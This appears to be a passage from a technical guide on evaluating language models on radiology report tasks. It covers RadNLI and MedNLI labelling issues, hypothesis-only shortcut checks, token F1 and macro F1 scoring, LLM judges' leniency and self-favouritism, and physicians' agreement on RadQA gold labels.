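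The annotators may have treated the earlier pneumothorax as background and asked only whether the new information in the sentence followed, which is defensible. Linguists call what a sentence takes for granted a presupposition. A presupposition remains when the sentence is negated, so "the previously seen pneumothorax is still visible" also assumes an earlier one. The published definitions of the three labels don't say how to treat presuppositions, so two careful annotators could disagree about this pair without either making a mistake.

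Bannur, Hyland and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Exploit Temporal Structure for Biomedical Vision–Language Processing*, found that about 40% of MIMIC-CXR reports explicitly describe a change since an earlier scan. Words such as "again", "persistent" and "resolved" presuppose something about the earlier scan. A new test needs a written rule for labeling pairs that contain such words, and the safest rule is to label a pair neutral whenever the premise does not support the presupposition.

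### What "contradiction" means

The download page defines entailment as "The hypothesis can be inferred from the premise" and contradiction as "The hypothesis can NOT be inferred from the premise". Neutral covers pairs whose relation is undetermined. Taken literally, the second definition is wrong because it also includes neutral pairs. The first pair in the table has the gold label neutral, but it would be a contradiction under this definition because normal blood vessels can't be inferred from a normal heart size.

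Under the usual definition, a hypothesis contradicts the premise if it must be false whenever the premise is true. For the premise "No pleural effusions or pneumothorax", the hypothesis "There is a large pneumothorax" is a contradiction and "The heart is enlarged" is neutral. The table's labels fit this definition, so the annotators probably used it and the published definition is probably misworded.

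Liu, Hyland and colleagues (2023) nevertheless copied the wording into their instructions to GPT-4 in *Exploring the Boundaries of GPT-4 in Radiology*. GPT-4 still did well, presumably because it had learned the ordinary meaning of the three labels, and the team judged some of its remaining errors to be faults in the gold labels. A model that follows instructions more literally could lose points by applying the wording as written, so testers should write out the usual definition in the prompt.

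### MedNLI and its shortcuts

RadNLI's makers first tried training their checker on MedNLI, which was built differently. For *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain*, Romanov and Shivade (2018) took premises from the "Past Medical History" sections of MIMIC-III notes and asked clinicians to write three hypotheses for each: one definitely true of the patient, one that might be true and one definitely false. For the premise "Patient has type II diabetes", the instructions gave "Patient suffers from a chronic condition" as an example of a true sentence and "Patient has hypertension" as an example of a possible one. Clinicians could use their medical knowledge and common sense.

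Four clinicians produced 14,049 sentence pairs from 4,683 premises in six weeks. In a pilot, two radiologists labelled each other's pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78. They disagreed mostly over "definitely true" and "maybe true", because one would consider what generally holds while the other considered exceptions, such as a patient who was lying or pregnant. After the pilot, there was only enough time and money for one label per pair.

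After training on MedNLI, Miura and colleagues' model got 80.9% of MedNLI's test items right, compared with 53.3% of RadNLI's. One likely reason is that the two datasets contain different material. MedNLI's premises average 20 words or word pieces and its hypotheses about six, and they cover drugs, symptoms and past illnesses. In RadNLI, both sentences come from radiology reports and describe images.

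The team then added 6,000 radiology pairs that a program had labelled by rule, and accuracy on RadNLI rose to 77.8%. The rules were crude, and one labelled a pair "entailment" if the sentences were similar and the first contained every medical term in the second. In the team's example, "The heart is mildly enlarged" entails that the heart "appears again mild-to-moderately enlarged", although "again" presupposes an earlier scan and "moderately" goes beyond "mildly". Even with noisy labels, the radiology pairs helped a great deal, but they could also teach a model to ignore presuppositions.

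MedNLI's second weakness comes from its written hypotheses. In *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, Herlihy and Rudinger (2021) trained a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses and their labels, without the premises. It got 62.6% of the test pairs right, against 33.3% for guessing. Romanov and Shivade had reported a similar result (61.9%). Adding the premises lowered the classifier's accuracy to 51%.

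Clinicians who must write three sentences for every premise fall into habits, and Herlihy and Rudinger tested for three of them. To write a true sentence, clinicians often replaced a specific term with a general one, such as "clindamycin" with "antibiotic". To write a possibly true sentence, they often supplied a plausible cause, such as a drug overdose for a confused patient. To write a false sentence, they often declared the patient well. This last habit was the most revealing, since 83.8% of the pairs that matched it were contradictions. Phrases such as "normal heart rhythm" and "normal vision" are rarely true of intensive-care patients, so a classifier can learn that "normal" signals a contradiction.

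A model that treats the word "normal" as a sign of contradiction would do badly in radiology, where "normal" is one of the most common words in a report. It might label "Pulmonary vascularity is normal" a contradiction of almost any sentence. This may partly explain why models trained on MedNLI do poorly on RadNLI, though Miura and colleagues did not test for it.

### The hypothesis-only check

Anyone building an entailment test can easily repeat Herlihy and Rudinger's experiment. The builder trains a simple classifier on the hypotheses and labels in the training set, without the premises, and compares its test-set score with that of a program that always gives the most common label. On a balanced test of 480 items, that program would score 33%, and a classifier score above about 38% would be unlikely to arise by chance. Such a score means that the classifier can predict some of the labels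 from the hypotheses alone.

If a small test has no training data, the builder can train on half of it and score on the other half. A pass is then weaker evidence that the test is free of shortcuts, because a few hundred examples may be too few to reveal one. The builder can also ask a general-purpose model to guess the labels from the hypotheses alone. If the model beats the baseline, it has either found a shortcut or seen the items in its training data.

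If a test fails, its builder can filter out the easy pairs. Herlihy and Rudinger repeatedly trained simple classifiers on random parts of MedNLI and set aside the pairs that were easy to classify. On the difficult pairs that remained, the hypothesis-only classifier's score fell from 63% to 40%, close to the 37% from always giving the most common label. They also suggest preventing the problem by first agreeing on a list of clinically useful inferences, so that annotators match premises to the list instead of inventing sentences under time pressure.

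RadNLI's labels should be harder to guess from the hypothesis alone than MedNLI's, since nobody wrote a RadNLI hypothesis to fit a label. But a short hypothesis makes fewer claims, so it is more likely to follow from the premise, and a classifier might exploit that. Machine-written pairs need to be checked for such patterns as much as MedNLI did. Messina, Vidal and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write many of the training pairs in *Extracting and Encoding*, and a language model asked for a false sentence can repeat certain patterns just as a clinician can.

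Passing the check does not rule out shortcuts that involve both sentences, such as word overlap. *Exploring the Trade-Offs* (2023) describes RadQNLI, a dataset that turns RadQA into sentence pairs by matching each question with sentences from the report. A pair is labelled "entailment" if the sentence contains the answer, which was true of only 4,391 of the 39,895 pairs. Sentences without the answer tended to share few words with the question, so the dataset's creators discarded the least similar ones, leaving 5,447 pairs without an answer. This method produces nearly 10,000 labelled pairs with little effort, but a question is neither true nor false, so the dataset has no contradictions and tests whether a model recognises an answer.

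### Pairs about change over time

Bannur and colleagues built a set of 361 sentence pairs to test whether models understand descriptions of change. Each pair is either a paraphrase or a contradiction, with no neutral label (Bannur, Hyland and colleagues, 2023, *MS-CXR-T*, the dataset's download page). A paraphrase amounts to entailment in both directions.

The team collected MIMIC-CXR sentences that mentioned a lung condition and contained a word for change, then made pairs in two ways. For 117 pairs, they matched existing sentences about the same body parts and findings, such as "Right mid and lower lung consolidations are unchanged" and a sentence reporting that the consolidation had worsened. For the other 244, they replaced the word for change in an existing sentence with one that a language model suggested. This turned "Interval worsening of the right-sided pneumothorax" into "Interval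 resolution of the right-sided pneumothorax", where "interval" means "since the last scan".

A radiologist then labelled the pairs and removed any that were unclear or ungrammatical, or whose sentences differed in some way unrelated to time. This review makes the gold labels more reliable and the test easier. In the swapped pairs, a model can often find the right label by comparing only two words. Always answering "contradiction" gives 61% accuracy, because 220 of the 361 pairs have that label.

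Liu, Hyland and colleagues reported that GPT-4 labelled 97.3% of the pairs correctly without any solved examples, so the test now does little to separate strong models. Most of GPT-4's errors came from pairs such as an "improvement" and a "decrease" in mild pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs). The gold label was paraphrase, but GPT-4's explanation was that one word described severity and the other amount. The team's radiologist found this pedantic but understandable, so the filtering had not removed all ambiguity.

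The same team made a similar two-way test from RadNLI by dropping its neutral pairs. This version no longer tests whether a model can distinguish between statements that follow and statements that only might be true, so a score on it should not be used in place of a score on the full test.

### Using entailment to check written reports

Researchers use entailment to check machine-written reports because two sentences can share most of their medical terms and still contradict each other, as in "The left-sided pleural effusion has increased" and "There is no left pleural effusion." Miura and colleagues' score therefore gave no credit for a shared term if its sentence contradicted the most similar sentence in the other report. They used the score to train and evaluate their report-writing model.

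The entailment step slightly improved the score's correlation with a separate measure of clinical accuracy, from 0.196 for a version that only matched terms to 0.255, but both correlations are weak. The entailment checker was right on only 77.8% of RadNLI's test items, which limits how much it could add.

A checker's errors can spread further when its verdicts become gold labels. *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports* used an entailment model with 80.0% accuracy on RadNLI's test set to label about 200,000 machine-written sentences. A sentence counted as correct if at least one sentence in the radiologist's report entailed it, and as a hallucination otherwise. If the model were wrong as often as on RadNLI, about 40,000 labels would be wrong. The true number could be lower, since confusing neutral with contradiction doesn't change the label, or higher,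 since machine-written sentences may be harder to judge.

The researchers then trained new models on these labels to detect hallucinations, and tested them on labels from the same source. The most accurate model agreed with the labels on 75.2% of test sentences. That figure measures agreement with the entailment model, so a detector would score higher by copying the entailment model's mistakes than by avoiding them.

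The rule would make some errors even with a perfect entailment model. Suppose a radiologist writes "No pleural effusion" and "No pneumothorax" as separate sentences, and the machine writes "No pleural effusion or pneumothorax". Neither of the radiologist's sentences entails the combined one, so the rule labels a correct sentence a hallucination. It also labels a true finding a hallucination if the radiologist left it out.

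RadNLI's pneumothorax pair shows how the opposite error could arise. A checker that had learned the pair's third label would accept "Previously seen pneumothorax is no longer visualized" whenever the radiologist wrote "No pleural effusions or pneumothorax". The machine-written report could then include a history of collapsed lung that nobody had recorded, and the sentence would go into the training data as correct.

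## Scoring a model's answers

Word overlap with the gold answer can be a poor measure of correctness, because a correct answer may share hardly any words with it and a wrong one may differ from it by a single "no". Changing the scoring method can shift a model's score by more than the gap between two models.

### Exact match, token F1 and macro F1

Exact match is the share of answers that are identical to a gold answer:

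exact match = identical answers / all questions

The usual scoring program first converts both texts to lower case and removes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". It was written for SQuAD, a large set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and researchers also use it for RadQA.

Token F1 gives credit for a partial match. It treats each word as a token and combines precision, *P*, with recall, *R*:

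*P* = shared words / words in the model's answer

*R* = shared words / words in the gold answer

token F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The score for a test is the average over its questions.

Macro F1 is for tasks with a fixed set of labels. For each label, the scorer counts the items that the model correctly gave that label (true positives, TP), those that it wrongly gave the label (false positives, FP) and those that should have had the label but got another (false negatives, FN):

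F1 for one label = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 values for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. In the invented pneumothorax test, a program that always answered no got nearly as many answers right as the model. The model's F1 is 0.68 for yes and 0.98 for no, which gives a macro F1 of 0.83. The program's values are 0 and 0.97, so its macro F1 is 0.49.

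Exact match suits answers with one sensible form, such as a multiple-choice letter or a measurement. Token F1 suits text spans, and macro F1 suits entailment and yes/no tests in which some labels are rare. Readers need to check which metric a paper reports, because results on different metrics are not directly comparable. On RadNLI, for example, Miura and colleagues reported accuracy, the share of correct labels, whereas Liu and colleagues reported F1.

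### How word overlap goes wrong

One RadQA question is "Are there any infiltrates in the lung?" The gold answer is "diffuse bilateral pulmonary opacities" in the findings and "pulmonary edema" in the impression. The answers below are these two gold answers and three invented ones.

| Model's answer | Exact match | *P* | *R* | Token F1 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse bilateral pulmonary opacities | 1 | 4/4 | 4/4 | 1.00 | Yes |
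| Yes, there are diffuse bilateral opacities | 0 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Yes | 0 | 0/1 | 0/4 | 0 | Yes, but brief |
| Pulmonary edema | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.33 | Yes, according to the impression |
| No diffuse bilateral pulmonary opacities | 0 | 4/5 | 4/4 | 0.89 | No |

The last answer denies the finding but gets the second-highest token F1, because the formula gives "no" the same weight as any other extra word. Under exact match, the denial and three correct answers all score zero.

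These metrics worked reasonably well for the models of their time. An extractive model could only select a span of the report, so it could not produce a denial that the radiologist had not written. It could still drop the "no" from "no pneumothorax" and score 0.67, but most of its errors were spans in the wrong place or with the wrong boundaries, which word overlap measures fairly well. A general-purpose model writes its own sentences, so it can add a "no" that is not in the report, and it can lose points for adding polite phrases to a correct answer.

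Extra words can greatly lower a model's token F1. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) tested one model, GPT-4o-mini, on questions about long conversations and changed only the instructions for answering. Average token F1 was 18.7 with one prompt, 36.1 with another and 52.9 with a prompt that asked for terse answers. In one example, the answer "Sweden" scores 1.00 and "The country is Sweden" scores 0.40. A scoring program that removes "the" would give the longer answer 0.50.

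Asking for the exact span reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Sinha and McDonald told their 13 models to return the shortest verbatim span that answered each RadQA question. With no solved examples in the prompt, 19.5% of the models' responses matched a gold span exactly, and another 35.4% had a token F1 of at least 0.5. Only 1.9% gave an answer that barely overlapped with the gold span. Most of the lost marks therefore came from wrong span boundaries and wrong decisions about whether to answer.

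But some of the gap to human performance is real. Sinha and McDonald also used RadGraph F1, which compares the medical findings and body parts in two texts and how they relate, so it depends less on where a span begins and ends. On questions that two physicians had answered, the models reached 81% of the physicians' agreement with each other by token F1 and 73% by RadGraph F1. If span boundaries explained the whole gap, it should have been smaller by RadGraph F1.

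### Choices inside the scoring program

When a question has several accepted answers, the usual program compares the model's answer with each and keeps the best score. In the example, "pulmonary edema" scores 0.33 against the gold answer from the findings alone and 1.00 if the scorer also accepts the one from the impression. When a model gave several answers, Sinha and McDonald likewise kept the best, which affected about 6% of answers. A model could raise its score under this rule by listing many spans, so a tester should either limit the number or score the whole list as one answer.

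Because a correct refusal earns full marks, the overall F1 mixes two abilities:

overall F1 = (sum of F1 on answerable questions + number of correct refusals) / all questions

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick had nearly equal overall scores on RadQA, but Sonnet did better on the unanswerable questions and Maverick did slightly better on the answerable ones. Calculated back from Sinha and McDonald's figures, Sonnet's scores were about 66 on the answerable questions and 88 on the unanswerable ones, and Maverick's were about 69 and 77.

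The credit for refusing also means that a program that always refuses scores 25.1 on Sinha and McDonald's test set. The emrQA-only model that Soni and colleagues tested, which refused almost everything, scored 35.2 on their RadQA test set and 25.1 on their development set. The two teams may therefore have used the name "test set" for different questions. If so, their results can't be safely compared. Before comparing a new score with a published one, a tester can check whether a program that always refuses gets the same score on both sets.

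Models also decline to answer for reasons unrelated to the report, for example by telling the user to consult a radiologist. If the scoring program treats this as "the report does not answer the question", the model gets credit for it on every unanswerable question, even if it has not read the report. It is safer to count such responses separately and give them no credit.

Outputs that the program cannot parse raise the same issue. Sinha and McDonald asked for three fields: the spans, a yes/no flag for whether the question was answerable, and a short reason. They retried failed calls and scored those that still failed as refusals, which get full marks on unanswerable questions. This hardly mattered in their test, where only 3 of 31,928 responses failed, but it would inflate the score of a model that often broke the format. If a response flagged the question as answerable but gave no span,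 they counted it as an answer, and therefore as wrong.

### When the format changes the answer

Testers often require a model to return only a number or label, because a program can read such an answer more easily. Nowroozi, Bondarenko and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of this requirement in *Large Language Models in Radiologic Numerical Tasks*. They used 300 reports for each of three tasks: finding the lowest T-score (a measure of bone density), the largest diameter of the common bile duct and the largest lung nodule. Each task required the current value, not one from an earlier scan.

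In the first round, the models answered concisely in their own words, and two reviewers marked whether the value was right. In the second round, the models were told to give only the value, and an answer with any additional descriptive text counted as wrong. Llama 3.1 8B is a small open-weight model without built-in reasoning. DeepSeek's distilled version of it learned to reason by imitating a larger model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's two models learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

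| Model | T-score: own words → value only | Bile duct | Lung nodule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.7% → 37.3% | 86.0% → 67.0% | 95.3% → 92.3% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama 8B | 98.7% → 89.7% | 96.3% → 74.7% | 97.7% → 84.0% |
| o1-mini | 99.3% → 99.0% | 99.0% → 99.3% | 97.3% → 97.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99.0% → 99.0% | 99.7% → 99.3% | 99.7% → 100% |

Llama's score on the T-score task fell by 61 points even though the reports were the same. The prompt and the marking changed together, so the drop includes both wrong values and right values that were marked wrong because they came with extra words. A more lenient scoring program could accept those right values. The wrong values may occur because a model without built-in reasoning compares values as it writes, which it can't do if it answers with only a number. This doesn't explain why the distilled model, which reasons before answering,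 still lost 9 to 22 points.

Output format can affect reasoning models too. Bahaaeldin, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of structured output constraints*, gave five models 100 request forms and asked them to choose the type of scan, the body region, the contrast phases and the urgency. When the models had to fill in fixed fields, the share of forms that GPT-5-Thinking got entirely right fell from 76% to 53%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 53% to 66%. The shares for the three open-weight models changed by 3 percentage points or less. The task was choosing scans, and the fixed fields also limited the permitted choices, so the result may not apply to report questions. Still, a single format may favour some models over others. A tester can try two formats on the development patients, or let each model write freely and then mark its final answer in an agreed way.

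### How an LLM judge works

An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's answers. Testers use one when correct answers can be worded in too many ways for word matching and clinicians don't have time to read every answer.

1. The tester writes a rubric. For report questions, it might define a correct answer as one that has the same medical meaning as a gold answer, whatever its wording, and that adds nothing the report does not support.
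2. For each item, a program sends the judge the rubric, the question, the gold answers and the model's answer. Adding the report helps in cases such as "pulmonary edema", which a judge with only the gold answer from the findings might reject.
3. The judge returns a verdict in a fixed form, such as "correct" or "incorrect", often with a reason that a person can check.
4. The program counts the verdicts. If the judge's output is unreadable, it asks again.

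A judge following this rubric should accept the first four answers in the infiltrates example and reject the denial. The judge doesn't need to see every answer. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025), which covers four general question sets, sends the judge only the answers that fail exact match. On those sets, exact match and F1 scored the models lower than human graders did.

More elaborate judges break the comparison into parts. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) compares a machine-written report with a radiologist's in three stages. A language model lists the findings in each report, then matches findings that concern the same thing, even when one report affirms what the other denies. Fixed rules then check whether each pair agrees on presence and on left or right, while the model grades looser differences, such as severity. When radiologists audited 60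 studies, they confirmed 98.5% of the matches and 93.6% of the errors that the system counted. Fixed rules could also help with short answers, because token F1 misses the difference between "no effusion" and "effusion".

### Judges on generated reports

Most research on radiology judges concerns whole reports that a model has written from a scan. The judge compares each report with the radiologist's own, and researchers check whether its scores follow radiologists' opinions. Word-overlap scores follow them poorly. In *RadEval*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had radiologists count the errors in 624 machine-written texts, three for each radiologist's text. Across the whole set, neither BLEU nor ROUGE, two standard overlap scores, had a correlation with the number of serious errors that was distinguishable from zero. BLEU did better at ranking the three versions of the same report, but the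 correlation was still weak, at 0.15 in magnitude.

Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities and Anatomies*, tested judges beyond chest X-rays. One of their two datasets covers 9 types of scan and 22 body regions and has expert scores from 0 to 5. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of report pairs that the judge and the experts rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the ten models on this dataset, at 0.463. Ignoring ties, this means it ordered about 73% of pairs as the experts did, compared with 50% for guessing.

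Performance varied by scan type and body region. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, tau was 0.56 for CT reports and 0.36 for CT scans of blood vessels, though some of the groups were small. Asking for more reasoning often worsened performance. With an older prompt that lists errors, Claude Opus fell from 0.449 at low reasoning effort to 0.200 at high effort. Training Qwen3, a 30-billion-parameter open-weight model, on the expert scores raised its tau to 0.578 on that dataset. The trained model reached only 0.185 on the chest X-ray dataset, so a judge that does well on one dataset may do poorly on another.

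Judges that ranked reports well did not necessarily count errors accurately. Most overcounted errors in reports with fewer than six and undercounted them in reports with more than six. When Bologna and colleagues added errors to real reports, the judges caught most invented findings but undercounted missing findings whenever a report had more than one.

In *Beyond Scalar Scores*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at the opposite fault, treating harmless differences as errors. They gave eight language models 400 pairs of chest X-ray reports. In 200 pairs, the second report contained an error that could affect diagnosis or treatment. In the other 200, it differed only in ways clinicians considered harmless, such as a synonym or a negligible change in a measurement. The models either found and graded the differences in a single response (one-pass judging) or listed them first and then graded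 each in a separate call (two-pass judging).

| Judge | One pass: errors caught | One pass: harmless changes accepted | Two passes: errors caught | Two passes: harmless changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 42.5% | 95.0% | 69.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% | 84.0% | 98.0% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0% | 57.5% | 65.0% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.5% | 8.0% | 95.5% | 9.0% |

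When judging in one pass, seven of the eight models caught more than 90% of the errors, but only Claude Sonnet 4.5 also accepted more than two thirds of the harmless changes. Judging in two passes helped GPT-5.1 and hurt Claude, so there is no general reason to use a second pass. Even a judge that catches 98.5% of errors may reject many correct answers, so both rates matter.

### What carries over to short answers

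An answer to a report question usually contains one statement, while a generated report contains many, so the judges' trouble with counting missing findings should matter less for short answers. The correlations are also less relevant, because longer reports have more room for errors and part of a judge's apparent skill may come from report length. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that counting the findings in both reports gave a correlation with radiologists' error counts of 0.29 on one dataset and 0.26 on another, compared with 0.57 and 0.40 for the paper's judge.

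Over-penalising harmless rewording is the more worrying result, because testers use a judge on short answers to allow for rewording. This problem may be milder when there is only one fact to compare, but Lu and colleagues' figures don't show whether it is.

The nearest direct evidence comes from questions that test medical knowledge rather than questions about reports. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had five models answer 3,800 questions from flashcards that German medical students use. Ten physicians and nine LLM judges marked the answers. As in report question answering, the answers are short and a gold answer is available.

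To compare judges and physicians fairly, the team measured each physician's agreement with the majority of the other nine on a core set of 200 questions. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.709. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the majority of all ten physicians, and the other judges ranged from 0.327 to 0.616. Combining the verdicts of five judges barely improved agreement.

Philipp and colleagues also found signs of favouritism. Four of the five judges that had written some of the answers scored their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points higher than judges from other model families did. In five of six comparisons, a judge also scored another model from its own family higher, by 4 to 12 points. Part of this could be general leniency, since the team did not adjust for how leniently each judge scored other answers. Either way, a bias of 8 points can reverse the ranking of two models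 with similar scores. The judges also rarely abstained to signal doubt. Gemini 3 Flash never did, whereas the typical physician abstained on 14% of answers to the hardest questions.

Judges also do not err in a consistent direction. Lu and colleagues' judges were too strict, but the judges in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), which tests whether models express suitable uncertainty, were more lenient than the clinicians on 50 items. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians, Gemini and GPT-5 used the same rubric to mark the same answers to a set of diagnostic cases. The average mark was 74% from the physicians, 74% from Gemini and 59% from GPT-5. A tester therefore cannot know in advance whether a judge will be too strict or too lenient on a new set of questions.

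### A procedure for scoring

1. **Choose the metric before running any model.** Write down the accepted answers, how to treat refusals and unreadable outputs, and what the output should look like. Then score a few invented answers by hand, including a denial that reuses the gold answer's words. Changing the metric after seeing the results makes it easy to pick the one that favours a preferred model.
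2. **Keep the judge's family apart from the models under test.** If the test includes GPT and Claude models, use a judge from neither family. If it includes every major family, use two judges from different families, leave out each judge's verdicts on its own relatives, and report the two sets of scores separately. Hide the names of the models from the judge.
3. **Have clinicians grade a sample.** Two clinicians could independently mark about 200 answers from all the models, without seeing the models' names or the judge's verdicts. Most of the sample should be answers that failed exact match, because the others need little judgement.
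4. **Report how well the judge agrees with the clinicians, beside how well they agree with each other.** Raw agreement is not enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found agreement rates from 66% to 96% across 13 studies, with a median of 83%, but a high rate can go with a low kappa. In Philipp and colleagues' test, one judge agreed with the physicians on 79% of answers with a kappa of only 0.44. Also give the share of good answers that the judge rejected and the share of bad ones that it accepted.
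5. **Break the agreement down by type of question.** *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) is a good model. Its automated grader had a kappa of 0.861 against the majority of three physicians overall, but 0.697 on whether an answer applied the evidence properly, where individual physicians managed only 0.48 to 0.69. For radiology reports, the useful groups would be denials, hedged findings, changes over time and unanswerable questions. If the judge does poorly on one group, clinicians should mark that group themselves.

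## Finding out whether the gold labels are right

All of these scoring methods compare a model's answer with a gold label, so an error in the label causes an error in the score. Nobody can look up the true answer to a question about a report. The gold label comes from one or two people reading the text, or from a program, and researchers usually check it by having other people read the same text.

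### Measuring agreement

Before publishing a test, its builders can ask two people to label the same items separately and count how often they agree. If the test has a fixed set of labels, the builders should also report kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. Experts who reviewed 500 question-answer pairs generated from chest X-ray reports for *CliQ-RRG* (2026) agreed 83% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.77. *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of labels for enlarged lymph nodes in chest CT reports. The two sets agreed 79% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.31. Both sets marked most reports as negative, so chance alone would have produced agreement on about 70% of them.

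Extractive answers don't come from a fixed list of labels, so there is no obvious figure for chance agreement. Test builders usually treat one annotator's answers as the gold labels, score the other annotator's answers against them, and report exact match and token F1.

High agreement shows that the labellers are consistent, but they may share a mistake. If both read "heart size unchanged" as "heart size normal", they will agree on a wrong label. Low agreement is easier to interpret, because when two labellers give conflicting answers, either at least one of them is wrong or the item is ambiguous.

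### How often RadQA's physicians agreed

Soni and colleagues compared the two RadQA physicians' answers before the physicians had discussed them. The answers were identical for 50.4% of the 6,148 question-answer pairs, and the token F1 between them was 69.3. Agreement improved little with practice. Token F1 was 68.0 on the first 100 reports, which the physicians discussed in batches of 10 to learn the task, and 69.5 on the rest, which they discussed in batches of 100. The disagreements therefore probably came more from the questions and the shortest-span rule than from inexperience.

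The team then sorted 100 randomly chosen disagreements by type. Some belong to more than one.

| What the physicians disagreed about | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the report answers the question | 27% | Asked about fluid within the lung tissue, one marked a phrase about fluid around the lung and the other marked no answer |
| Relevant clinical information that one left out | 25% | "no pleural effusion" or "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax" |
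| Extra detail related to the question | 21% | "new region of consolidation" or just "consolidation" |
| Specific details that one left out | 18% | "line" or "Left internal jugular line" (a tube in a neck vein) |
| Extra detail unrelated to the question | 16% | Asked about a nerve stimulator, one also marked old rib fractures |
| Slips in marking the text | 1% | A missing last letter |

A clinician would not care about many of these differences, but would care whether the report answers the question. The physicians gave different answers to 49.6% of the pairs, so if the sample is typical, they disagreed about answerability in roughly 13% of all pairs (0.27 × 49.6%). The 13 models that Sinha and McDonald tested without solved examples were wrong about answerability at a similar rate, with needless refusals making up 8.7% of their responses and false answers 4.4%, or 13.1% in total. The comparison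 is rough, because the physicians judged the findings and impression separately and the models judged the whole report. Still, some of the models' errors may be on questions that physicians also found hard to decide.

One of these questions asked whether the X-ray showed "any consolidated lungs". One physician marked a phrase about patchy opacities at both lung bases, and the other marked no answer. They settled on the opacities. An opacity is not always consolidation, but a model that declined to answer would score zero, even though one of the two physicians had also marked no answer.

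### Three measures of human performance

The human performance figure that readers usually see for RadQA is 84.5, not 69.3. Soni and colleagues scored two physicians' answers against the final gold labels for the test set and averaged the two scores, 90.3 and 78.7.

However, the two physicians had decided those gold labels together. Where the test set kept both of their answers, each physician got full marks for matching their own, an advantage a model doesn't have. The score of 90.3, which Soni and colleagues call the best human performance, also depends on whose answers were kept after the discussions. On the training set, the physician who scored 90.3 got only 81.1, while the other got 84.7.

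Sinha and McDonald also calculated the physicians' token F1 against each other on the 280 test questions with two gold answers, which was 93.5. Both answers had been kept for these questions, so the most serious disagreements were already excluded, and the figure overstates how well two physicians agree on the whole test. It is a reasonable target for questions with clear answers, on which the models averaged 75.6.

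| Comparison | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The two physicians before discussion, all 6,148 pairs | 50.4 | 69.3 |
| Each physician against the gold labels, test set, averaged | 75.4 | 84.5 |
| The two physicians on 280 test questions with two gold answers | 74.6 | 93.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash against the gold labels, test set | 48.2 | 74.8 |

The fairest comparison would be with a third physician who had no part in making the labels and whose answers were scored in the same way as a model's, but RadQA has no such physician. A third physician would probably score above 69.3, because the discussions removed some slips and the test accepts two answers to many questions, but below 84.5. Gemini 3 Flash, at 74.8, and the best fine-tuned model, at 77.5, both fall within that range. The gap between 74.8 and 84.5 therefore does not show whether Gemini 3 Flash reads reports as well as an independent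 physician would.

### GPT-4's errors on RadNLI

Once a test is in use, researchers often check its labels by looking at the items that a strong model got wrong. Liu and colleagues did this in 2023 with GPT-4, which reached a macro F1 of 89.3 on RadNLI when told to reason before answering, compared with 79.8 for the best earlier radiology model. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, but their review of its errors is still a useful check on RadNLI's gold labels.

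GPT-4 disagreed with the gold label on 45 of the 480 test items. The researchers read its answers and explanations, judged the easier cases themselves and passed those that needed medical expertise to a radiologist. They concluded that 18 of the 45 were label noise, meaning that GPT-4 was arguably right and the gold label wrong. Another 13 were logical errors, such as reversing the direction of entailment or expecting the hypothesis to repeat everything in the premise. The other 14 were errors of radiology knowledge, such as not recognising that a "mildly enlarged" heart contradicts one that is "top normal" in size (at the upper end of normal).

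The 27 genuine errors are 5.6% of 480 items, but Liu and colleagues' summary gives a mistake rate of 5.8%, which corresponds to 28 errors. They probably took that rate from their separate breakdown of errors over five runs of GPT-4, which also implies 28. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

The judgements are less certain than the counts suggest. In one item, the premise describes opacities in two parts of the lungs that may be atelectasis or infection. The hypothesis describes a "minimal" opacity at the left base that suggests minor atelectasis. The gold label is entailment. GPT-4 answered neutral, and the researchers counted this as a mistake because it had not recognised that the left base and the left lower lobe are the same place. But the premise does not establish that the opacity is minimal, and infection remains possible. Neutral is at least defensible, so there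 may be more than 18 bad labels even among the 45 items the team reviewed.

### When "present" and "absent" are not enough

Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on labels from Chest ImaGenome, a dataset based on MIMIC-CXR reports. For each piece of text, GPT-4 decided whether pleural effusion, atelectasis, pneumonia and pneumothorax were present or absent. When given ten solved examples similar to each test item, it disagreed with the gold labels on 30 of 1,955 items. The team judged 20 of these items ambiguous and attributed 5 to label noise and 5 to mistakes by GPT-4. In one ambiguous case, the radiologist saw no large effusions but wrote that small ones would be hard to exclude. The gold label was "absent" and GPT-4 answered "present".

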